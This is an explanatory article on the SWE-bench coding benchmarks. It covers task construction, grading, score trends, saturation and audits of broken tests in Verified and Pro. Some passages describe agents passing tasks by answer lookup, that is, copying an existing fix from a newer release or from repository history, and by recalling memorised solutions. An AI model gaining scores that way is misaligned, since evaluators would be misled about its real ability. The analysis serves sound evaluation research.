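# What saturated coding benchmarks show about AI capability: SWE-bench and its successors

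## How a coding benchmark turns a bug report into a score

SWE-bench tests how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems can repair and extend real software. A system receives the source code of an existing program, along with a written bug report or feature request, and has to change the code to fix the bug or add the feature. Automated tests then check whether the change works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023) because the coding tests of the time mostly set self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. A benchmark is a test with a fixed list of tasks and a fixed way of scoring. AI developers use benchmarks to compare language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to follow progress from one model to the next.

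In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the best-known version of the benchmark, a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked. OpenAI's model at the time solved about a third of them, and in 2026 the best systems came close to the maximum score. Brand and Denain (2025) argued in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that saturating the benchmark would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python code on their own. Eight months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because gains increasingly reflected how much of it was in a model's training data. What a near-perfect score shows about AI capability depends a good deal on how each task is created and scored.

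### Repositories, issues and pull requests

A repository contains a software project's code and the record of past changes to it. An issue is a ticket on which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, often written to resolve an issue and often accompanied by new tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and check the result. Maintainers are the people responsible for the project, and they decide whether to merge a pull request, or accept it into the code. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, do this work in public on the website GitHub.

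### How SWE-bench builds a task

A merged pull request that resolved an issue provides a problem, an accepted answer and a way to mark other answers, which is most of what an exam question needs. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python repositories, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, which left 11,407 candidates.

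The researchers then split each pull request into two patches, files that list the lines to remove and the lines to add. The test patch contains the changes to test files, and the gold patch contains the rest, the human developers' fix, which serves as the reference solution. For each candidate, they restored the repository to its state just before the fix, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran them again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed in the first run and passed in the second. This step also removed candidates that would not install or run, leaving 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

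Comparing the two runs sorts the tests used for scoring into two groups. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, labelled FAIL_TO_PASS, show whether the reported problem is gone. Tests that pass both times, labelled PASS_TO_PASS, show whether the rest of the program still works. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. The researchers also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the gold patch, since nobody could guess the function's name from the issue. Later audits found that some of these tasks remained.

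Most fixes are short, and much of the difficulty is finding where to make them. The average repository in the dataset has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the median gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually in a single function.

### One task from start to finish: django-11099

The task django-11099 is numbered after a pull request to Django. It comes from a ticket on the project's issue tracker, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, in which Grosse reported that two of Django's username checks accepted names ending in a newline, the invisible character that marks a line break.

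Both checks use a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes which texts are acceptable. In this pattern `^` stands for the start of the name, the square brackets list the permitted characters, the plus sign after them means "one or more of these", and `$` stands for the end. The trouble is a quirk of Python: `$` matches at the very end of a text and also just before a newline that closes it. So "joe" passes, as it should, and "joe" followed by a newline passes too. The symbol `\Z` matches only at the very end. The fix changes the end of the pattern:

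```
before:  regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
after:   regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The same pattern appears in two checks, one for ASCII usernames and one for usernames in any script, so the gold patch makes this change twice in one file.

A model that attempts the task receives the text of the issue and the Django repository as it stood before the fix. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) reprints the SWE-bench Verified problem statement, which is Grosse's description from the ticket. The model does not receive the gold patch or the new tests, and it submits its own patch.

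In this case the issue includes nearly the whole answer, since Grosse proposed a corrected pattern, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. In another analysis of the benchmark, Aleithan and colleagues called such hints "solution leak" and argued that they make the tasks unrealistically simple. Brand and Denain disagree, because people who report bugs in open-source projects often suggest a fix, and many projects ask them to, so a benchmark without such hints would be less realistic. They seem right about realism, but a task like this one measures little of the ability to work out a solution.

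The Linux distribution Debian keeps a copy of Django's *test_validators.py* from a version after the fix. It contains one grading test for each username check. Each test runs through a list of good names that the check must accept and a list of bad names that it must reject. Both lists of bad names include "trailingnewline" with a newline at the end, an entry missing from Debian's copy of a much older version. Both updated tests would fail on the unrepaired code because the checks accept that name. Some twenty other tests in the file cover password rules, such as minimum length and lists of common passwords. These are unrelated to the bug and must still pass after the repair.

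To grade a patch, a script restores the old code, installs it, adds the test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. It never compares the model's patch with the gold patch, so Grosse's own version with `\A` would pass. The project kept `^`, but a developer on the ticket confirmed that the two behave alike here. A clumsier patch would also pass, such as one that left both patterns alone and added a separate rule against names ending in a newline. A patch that corrected only one of the two checks would fail the entire task, as would an otherwise correct patch with a typo that stopped the file from loading.

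### Agents and harnesses

In the first experiments with SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues gave the model a single prompt containing the issue and files chosen by a keyword search, and took the patch it wrote in reply. The model could not open any other files. With room for 27,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), in almost half of the tasks the search missed every file that the gold patch edits, so the model had to repair code it had not been shown.

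Most later systems are agentic, meaning the model works in a loop. It issues a command, such as searching the repository for a word, opening a file, replacing some lines or running a program. Software around the model runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. This continues for many steps until the model submits a patch. On django-11099, an agent might search for "UsernameValidator", open the file, change the two lines, and write a short script that tests both checks on a name ending in a newline.

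The loop gives the model a chance to correct its mistakes. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an agent of this kind, reproduces a step in which the model tried to edit one of Django's form files and received an error message. The edit used two names, `format_html` and `format_html_join`, that the file did not define. The message also showed how the faulty lines would have looked, so that the model could try again. With a single prompt and reply, the mistake would have gone into the submitted patch.

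The harness is everything around the model during a test run: the prompt, the tools, the loop, the token budget, network access and the state of the repository. Some sources call part of this the "scaffold". (An "evaluation harness" is different. It is the software that runs the grading tests.) Some harnesses generate several candidate patches and choose among them, while the one that the official SWE-bench website uses to compare models gives the model only a command line. Even with this simple harness, results from the first and second major versions are not necessarily comparable, according to the site, because the two versions parse the model's commands differently. The choice of harness can change scores greatly. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller edition of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold.

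### From graded tasks to a percentage

The main score is the resolve rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks on which the submitted code passes all the grading tests. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 percentage points, with no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a run that ends without a valid patch all count equally as failures. When Jimenez and colleagues examined the failures in their first results, they found that most of the failed patches had not made even one failing test pass. Chance also affects the score, since a model can solve a task on one attempt and miss it on the next. For this reason, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs several trials of each task in its own evaluations.

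A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the highest attainable score that their scores no longer distinguish them or show whether they are still improving. The highest attainable score can be below 100% because some tasks have tests that reject correct solutions.

Two other terms describe ways a model can pass a task without working out the fix. Contamination is exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. OpenAI compares it to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. django-11099 is at risk because Django publishes source code containing the corrected pattern on its documentation site, and developers train language models on large amounts of public code. Answer lookup is when an agent finds the existing fix during the test run instead of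 devising one. An agent with internet access could download a newer release of Django and copy the two lines. It could also find the fix offline if its copy of the repository included the project's later history. Blocking access to the network and the later history prevents answer lookup but not contamination, which occurs during training.

All these tasks are execution tasks, meaning that someone else has already chosen and specified the work, and the result can be checked. In the case of django-11099, Grosse noticed an obscure quirk and thought it worth reporting, and a maintainer accepted the ticket. During review, someone pointed out that the tests did not cover a newline at the start of a name, and a developer looked into it before the project merged the change. The benchmark begins after the ticket has been accepted, and it replaces the review with a script. It does not test the ability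 to decide what ought to be done, which is a large part of many programmers' jobs.

### What a score is evidence of

A resolve rate is evidence of how well a model does on tasks like those in the benchmark, with the same set-up and the same grader. Other coding work can differ from the benchmark in any one of these respects, even if it matches in the other two.

The tasks may not represent the work someone has in mind. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, 87% of its issues are bug fixes, and annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. A system might score well on these tasks without cheating and still do badly on a vague request about a company's private code that is new to it.

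Problems with the harness are harder to spot from outside, because published scores seldom come with the harness used to produce them. A weak harness can make a model score below its ability. If the harness leaves the repository's later history in place, the model can find the fix there and pass tasks it would otherwise fail, even when the tasks are well chosen and the tests are sound.

The tests that grade a patch can err in both directions. They reject a correct patch when they check for a detail that the issue never mentioned, and they accept a bad one when it breaks something they don't cover. SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the original test patch changed. Wang and colleagues, cited by Brand and Denain, ran the projects' whole test suites on model-written patches and found that some patches broke parts of the program that had worked before.

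## From 2% to near the ceiling: scores on SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

When Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, Anthropic's model Claude 2 solved 45 of the 2,294 tasks (1.96%). In September 2026, Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, at 97.0% on the checked edition's 500 tasks. Vals AI, which benchmarks other companies' models, no longer tests new releases on SWE-bench Verified because it considers the benchmark saturated.

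One of the largest jumps came in April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (a developer's account of a new model's test results and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) quotes a score of 93.9% from the card, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) adds that Anthropic reported all the figures itself and that nobody had independently verified them. Few outsiders could have, since Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

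| Date | System | Score | Task set | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Original, 2,294 tasks | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 16% | Original | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified, 500 tasks | OpenAI |
| By June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom harness | Verified | Brand and Denain |
| About August 2025 | Record at the time | 74.9% | Verified | OpenAI |
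| February 2026 | Record at the time | 80.9% | Verified | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified | Anthropic, as quoted in the LessWrong thread |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Verified, 500 tasks | Vals AI |

These scores come from different set-ups. Claude 2 answered a single prompt, GPT-4o worked inside an open-source harness called Agentless, and Vals AI gives nearly every model the same simple loop with a command line as its only tool. The number of tasks also varies. The research institute Epoch AI reports on its page for the benchmark that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI uses 484, leaving out tasks that do not run reliably on its machines. A model that solves 357 tasks scores 74.8% out of 477 and 71.4% out of 500, but the real effect is usually smaller because the model would have solved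 some of the missing tasks too. Epoch AI calculated that its 16 omissions would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

Developers can also choose how they obtain a score. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined all 99 entries then on the public leaderboard for Verified. Most came from companies, and the rules did not require entrants to explain how they got their results.

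Five models score 2 to 6 points lower in Vals AI's own runs than on Steel.dev, a website that collects mostly self-reported scores. Steel.dev lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 79.6% and 80.6%, while Vals AI's scores for them range from 74.2% to 78.8%. The order also changes, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 last of the five on Steel.dev but second at Vals AI.

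Scores also rose steeply over the past year in the common set-up, so changes of harness cannot account for the rise. Vals AI scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) at 70.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 78.2%, and Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%.

### Stanford's "60% to near 100%"

A widely repeated account of the rise comes from the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its summary gives the increase on SWE-bench Verified as "from 60% to near 100% in a single year". If these percentages were shares of tasks solved, they would conflict with the record of 80.9% that OpenAI reported in February 2026.

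The figures in Stanford HAI's summary are percentages of a human baseline, but the summary doesn't mention the baseline, which makes the claim easy to misread. According to the chapter on technical performance, Stanford HAI divides the best model's score each year by an established level of human performance, so 100% means matching the human baseline. The chapter dates the increase to between 2024 and 2025 and puts models still slightly below the baseline. It also gives an ordinary score for February 2026, when the best model on the official leaderboard solved about 76.8% of the tasks. That leaderboard uses one fixed set-up, which SWE-bench's maintainers deliberately do not tune for higher scores. Unsurprisingly, the best score reported by developers was a few points higher.

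The figures are consistent if the baseline is around 80%. "Near 100%" in 2025 would then mean solving nearly 80% of the tasks, and 60% in 2024 would mean solving about 48%. That is close to the 49% that Codesota, another website that collects scores, lists for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. The 80% baseline is inferred from the scores, but a baseline below 100% is plausible. OpenAI expected a typical software engineer to solve fewer than all the tasks in Verified, because the reviewers' time estimates assume someone who can find the solution.

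OpenAI's series looks slower than Stanford's mainly because it covers a shorter and later period. Scores rose 26 points between late 2024 and around August 2025, from 49% to 74.9%, then 6 points in the following six months. The year covered by Stanford's data includes most of the period of faster growth.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

The same GPT-4o model scored twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as on the original benchmark. OpenAI created Verified because it used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities, and had found that some tasks were nearly impossible. Those tasks made models look weaker than they were, so the benchmark was less reliable for detecting dangerous capabilities.

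One such task came from scikit-learn. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to phase out the setting, and their test requires the program to show a warning with the exact wording they had settled on while discussing the pull request. The issue doesn't mention the warning, so a model that made the setting work, which is a reasonable reading of the report, would fail.

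OpenAI had 93 software developers who knew Python review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people reviewing each one separately. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand. On separate scales from 0 to 3, the developers rated how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject a valid solution. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the task, and could report any other serious problem.

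A rating of 2 or 3 from a single reviewer was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with some overlap, and the procedure removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI acknowledged this was probably too strict, but preferred losing some good tasks to keeping bad ones. About 540 tasks remained. From these, OpenAI kept as many of the tasks estimated to take over an hour as it could, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

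SWE-bench Verified includes a much smaller share of the long tasks than of the short ones. About 22% of the reviewed tasks, or roughly 377, were estimated to take more than an hour, and only 45 of these are in Verified. That is about one in eight, compared with more than one in three of the short tasks. A likely reason is that a larger change can be made in more ways, so the description is more likely to omit details and the tests are more likely to accept only one particular solution.

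The shift towards short tasks explains only a little of the doubling in GPT-4o's score. If GPT-4o had solved no long tasks in the original set, its 16% would mean that it solved about 21% of the short ones. Short tasks make up 91% of Verified, up from 78% of the original set, so the same success rate would have raised its total to about 19%, well below the 33.2% it reached. OpenAI also grouped tasks by estimated time and found that scores, averaged over several harnesses, rose within the groups. The rise was clearest in the two shortest groups, where OpenAI had the most data. Scores would be expected to rise this way if the review had removed impossible tasks of every length.

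The review also removed tasks that were merely vague. Brand and Denain point out that some of these might have been solvable with more context, and that engineers often have to work from vague requests. The review made the benchmark fairer but less like ordinary engineering work.

### Short fixes in a few projects

Verified also has a narrower mix of projects than the original, with Django's share of the tasks rising from 37% to nearly half. According to Brand and Denain, over 80% of the tasks come from five projects: Django, the algebra library sympy, the documentation tool Sphinx, matplotlib and scikit-learn. The five smallest of the twelve repositories supply about 8%, so a system could fail every task from them and still score about 92%.

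Most of the tasks are bug fixes, but about 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis, which found that 78% of the changes touch only functions and that the average fix changes fewer than two functions. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

The reviewers' time estimates tend to increase with the size of the fix. The table below shows the estimates alongside the average number of changed lines, from Brand and Denain, and three models' scores, from Vals AI.

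| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | Average lines changed | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 5 | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 14 | 65% | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 | 26% | 43% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not given | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| All tasks | 500 | | 69.0% | 78.2% | 97.0% |

(OpenAI counts 196 tasks in the shortest group, two more than Vals AI.)

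The times are guesses, and may be too low. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix six of the issues. Four of the issues had been estimated at under 15 minutes, and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. As Brand and Denain say, six issues are too few to correct the estimates for the whole set. It is also not clear how well the engineers knew the code, and someone new to a project can easily spend an hour finding where a five-line fix belongs.

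Tasks under an hour make up 455 of the 500. A system that solved all of these and nothing longer would score 91%, higher than the record of February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 391 tasks in Vals AI's runs, about 372 of them under an hour, and failed more than half of the longer ones. A score in the high seventies therefore gave very little information about performance on longer tasks.

At 97% that is no longer true. Of the 94 tasks that separate Claude Opus 4.6 from Claude Opus 5, close to 60 take between 15 minutes and an hour. But the success rate changed most on the 45 tasks that take over an hour, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 19 and Claude Opus 5 about 41. This is better evidence than the total score of whether models can handle larger pieces of work, although 45 tasks is a small number and even these are mostly changes of around 50 lines.

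For some of the newest models, a task's estimated time hardly affects whether they solve it. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved every task estimated to take over an hour but only 95% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows nearly the same pattern. Many of the remaining failures are therefore more likely due to chance or to tests that reject correct work than to the length of the tasks.

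### Why the curve flattens

In February 2026, OpenAI observed that progress on the benchmark had slowed after large early gains. Some slowing is unavoidable on any test that stops at 100%. A model that improves from 80% to 90% halves its failures, from 100 tasks to 50, and gains 10 points. Halving them again adds only 5 points, and the next halving adds 2.5. Scores would therefore flatten even if models kept halving their failures at regular intervals.

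For this reason, the share of failures is often a better guide to progress near the top. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the record rose from 49% to 74.9%, and the failures fell by about half. In the next six months, the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the failures fell by about a quarter. So progress slowed somewhat, even allowing for the ceiling. Broken tasks, which no correct solution could pass, may have been part of the reason, since they make up a larger share of the failures as models solve more of the other tasks.

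Scores rose sharply again within weeks of the slowdown in early 2026, so the slowdown did not mark the limit of what models could score. By Anthropic's figures, the share of failures fell from 19.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 6.1% for Claude Mythos Preview two months later, a reduction of two thirds. The LessWrong commenter, who had been using SWE-bench scores to estimate how long a task models can complete, called it a "huge discontinuous jump" and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 5 has about one seventh as many failures as Claude Opus 4.6. The scores don't show how much of the later gain came from better programming and how much from having seen the answers in training.

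### How much a small lead means

Even a perfectly run test of 500 tasks has a margin of error, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. For a true success rate p and n tasks, the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 76.5% and 83.5%. The five models that Steel.dev lists between 79.6% and 80.6% are effectively tied.

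Comparing two models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise than comparing them on separate sets, since both face the same easy and hard tasks. The gap between their scores depends only on the tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. If there are 60 such tasks for two models near 80%, the standard error of the gap is about √60/500, or 1.5 points, and a lead of less than 3 points could easily be luck. With separate sets of tasks, that threshold would be about 5 points.

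At the top of Vals AI's leaderboard, the margins are smaller still. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro 482 and GPT-5.6 Sol 481. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would favour Claude Opus 5 most if it had solved all the same tasks and four more. Even then, if the two models were equally good and each was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four tasks, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty, so a lead of four tasks cannot meet that standard.

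Repeating the test helps with only part of the problem, because every trial uses the same 500 tasks. Anthropic averaged Claude Mythos Preview's results over five such trials, according to an unofficial summary of the system card. The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample of a larger body of work, so its margin of error applies only to similar fixes, not to programming in general.

The AIMS lab at Stanford University, which publishes task-by-task results for 134 systems, lists the benchmark as not saturated. Scores on Vals AI's leaderboard range from 7.8% to 97.0%, so the benchmark can still separate weak models from strong ones. Among the leading models, price now varies far more than score. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.10, while their scores differed by three tasks in 500.

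## Two audits that found broken tasks: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

By February 2026, the best systems were failing only about 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the record was rising slowly. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks, OpenAI reviewed the tasks that one of its own models kept failing and concluded that more than half were unfair. It then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a similar review.

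Unfair tasks matter most when interpreting the highest scores. A system that scores close to 100% must have passed some of them, which raises the question of how it did so.

### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), which in OpenAI's view made those tasks extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person.

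In 49 of the audited tasks (35.5%), the tests are too strict because they require details of the developers' fix that the issue doesn't mention. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests check features that the issue doesn't describe. The other 7 faulty tasks (5.1%) have miscellaneous problems.

The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too strict. Pylint checks Python code and comes with pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the code's structure. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. If a model fixed the diagrams but gave its own function a different name, Python would stop with an import error before running any test in that file. The task got past both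 the original benchmark's filter for such cases and OpenAI's 2024 review.

The tests for sympy-18199 cover three issues, but the task description includes only one of them. That issue concerns the sympy function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. A user reported that the function left out x = 0, which is a solution when p divides a exactly. The developers fixed this and the other two issues in the same pull request. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

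The 82 faulty tasks make up 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited and 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. Those tasks can't be impossible, but some may have lenient tests that accept wrong patches. An audit that begins with a model's failures is much more likely to find strict tests than lenient ones.

### What it takes to score above 83.6%

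If no model can honestly solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score is 418/500, or 83.6%, which is the benchmark's noise ceiling. On this estimate, the February record of 80.9% was about 14 tasks below the ceiling.

Later models scored well above it. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks in Vals AI's runs, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which means it passed at least 51 of them. OpenAI had already seen this problem in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible.

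The ceiling is not a hard limit because a test that rejects some correct patches can still accept others. Suppose a system's patches meet the unstated requirements in a share q of the faulty tasks. If the system also solves every sound task, its score is

83.6% + 16.4% × q

GPT-5.2's 31 tasks would be 38% of the 82, and with q at 38% the formula gives a score of about 90%. To score 97%, a system would need a q of at least 82%, or higher if it fails any sound tasks.

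A model can sometimes guess what the tests require. The name `get_annotation` resembles `get_visibility`, another function that the same test file imports, so a model that follows the project's naming habits might choose it. In sympy-18199, a model that rewrote the function to work for every kind of divisor might also fix the two unmentioned problems. Other requirements are much harder to guess. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a date field crashes when someone enters a huge number. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test requires the program to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the values the user had entered, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

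Memory is another possible explanation. In django-14725, the tests require a new setting named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django might have added such a setting in version 4.1 or 4.2. It had learned about the developers' solution in training. OpenAI got models from three companies to reproduce parts of other fixes from memory. A model could also have looked up the fix during the run if its harness allowed it.

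The audit may also have been too harsh. Reviewers can more easily show that one reasonable fix would fail than that every reasonable fix would. If many of the 82 tasks are merely harder than they should be, a strong programmer could pass a good number of them without cheating.

Aggarwal and Hu propose separating guessing from memory by asking models to supply the hidden details from the issue alone, then again with the repository available, and comparing models released at different times. A model that names `edit_only` without seeing any of Django's code is probably remembering it. Until someone runs this test on the newest models, the points above 83.6% are weak evidence of better programming. Guesswork and an over-strict audit could explain GPT-5.2's 31 tasks, but they are less convincing as the whole explanation for 67 out of 82.

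### A check on the audit

Aggarwal and Hu's main experiment tested whether strict tests reject correct patches. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the issue and tests for every task in Verified and judge whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. They flagged a task only when both models answered yes. Among tasks that already had good evidence either way, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

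The two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, more than the 82 in OpenAI's audit. Aggarwal and Hu used a lower bar, flagging a task even if most programmers would happen to make the choice its tests require. The top 30 systems on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests for the flagged tasks, removing only requirements that the issue did not specify. The unrepaired code still had to fail the new tests, while the developers' fix and patches that had passed the old tests still had to pass. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the reported problem, 61% passed the new tests.

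Loosening any test will let more patches through, including wrong ones. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. When the model was allowed to leave those tests alone, it changed none of them. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the original tests rejected many correct patches. It is weaker evidence of how many, because some patches may be wrong in ways that the new tests don't check. Another limitation is that Claude Opus 5.5 both wrote the new tests and served as one of the judges. If all the newly passing patches counted as correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits.

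### How Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using Verified, it advised developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had published this benchmark the previous September. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, including consumer apps, business software and developer tools.

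Many of Pro's design choices respond to weaknesses in Verified. In 161 of Verified's 500 tasks, the fix changes only one or two lines. Pro leaves out very small changes, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. No repository supplies more than about 100 tasks, so a system can't do well just by knowing Django. The tasks include new features as well as bug fixes, and the code is in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

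Scale AI also tried to keep the tasks out of training data. It chose open-source projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. The company reasoned that AI developers would avoid training commercial models on such code for legal reasons. This is a deterrent at best, since the code is still on the public internet. The stronger protection is to keep tasks private:

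| Part of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 repositories from startups | Scale AI publishes scores but not code |

The published scores that developers quote are nearly always for the 731 public tasks.

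To create a task, Scale AI took two consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature. People then wrote a description of the problem from the original discussion and added a list of requirements. The description is supposed to name any function or class that the tests call by name. Under this rule, the description for pylint-4551 would have included the name `get_annotation`, which models needed to create. Other reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad, and Scale AI ran the tests several times on the reference solution to find any that gave inconsistent results.

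The extra detail makes Pro fairer but changes what it measures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that models receive a detailed specification, so the scores reflect how well models implement it rather than how they handle an unclear request.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

Models that solved over 70% of Verified did much worse on Pro at first. Scale Labs' benchmark page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks. GPT-5 solved 14.9% of the tasks from the startups' private code. Eight months later, the best reported score on the public tasks was 80.3%.

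Part of this rise comes from changes in the set-up. A later version of Deng and colleagues' paper reports a score of 41.8% for GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting, with the same agent software, SWE-agent. Some runs in the paper had a spending limit of $2 per task, which may explain some of the difference. Claude Fable 5 scored the 80.3% in Anthropic's own harness, according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a web page that compiles scores. The top score on Scale AI's standard leaderboard in June 2026 was 59.1%, by GPT-5.4. These are different models, so the 21-point gap doesn't show how much the harness contributed. But comparing 23.3% with 80.3% overstates how much the models improved, because the lower score came from a weaker set-up.

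### The audit that led OpenAI to change its mind

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken. An automated filter first used the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents that could access the repository and run tests examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion before reading the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

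Many of the faults in Pro were of the same kinds that OpenAI had found in Verified, despite Scale AI's lists of requirements. Some tests required details that the description left out, and some descriptions omitted whole requirements. Other descriptions pointed models towards behaviour that the tests rejected. OpenAI blames the source of the tasks, because developers write tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and don't expect anyone to grade a different solution with them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch.

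A fourth kind of fault has the opposite effect. Some tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Tasks with such tests should not count against the noise ceiling, because a correct fix passes too. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Removing those tasks from the count gives:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
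|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks whose main fault is lenient tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Tasks likely to reject correct work | about 170 | about 180 |
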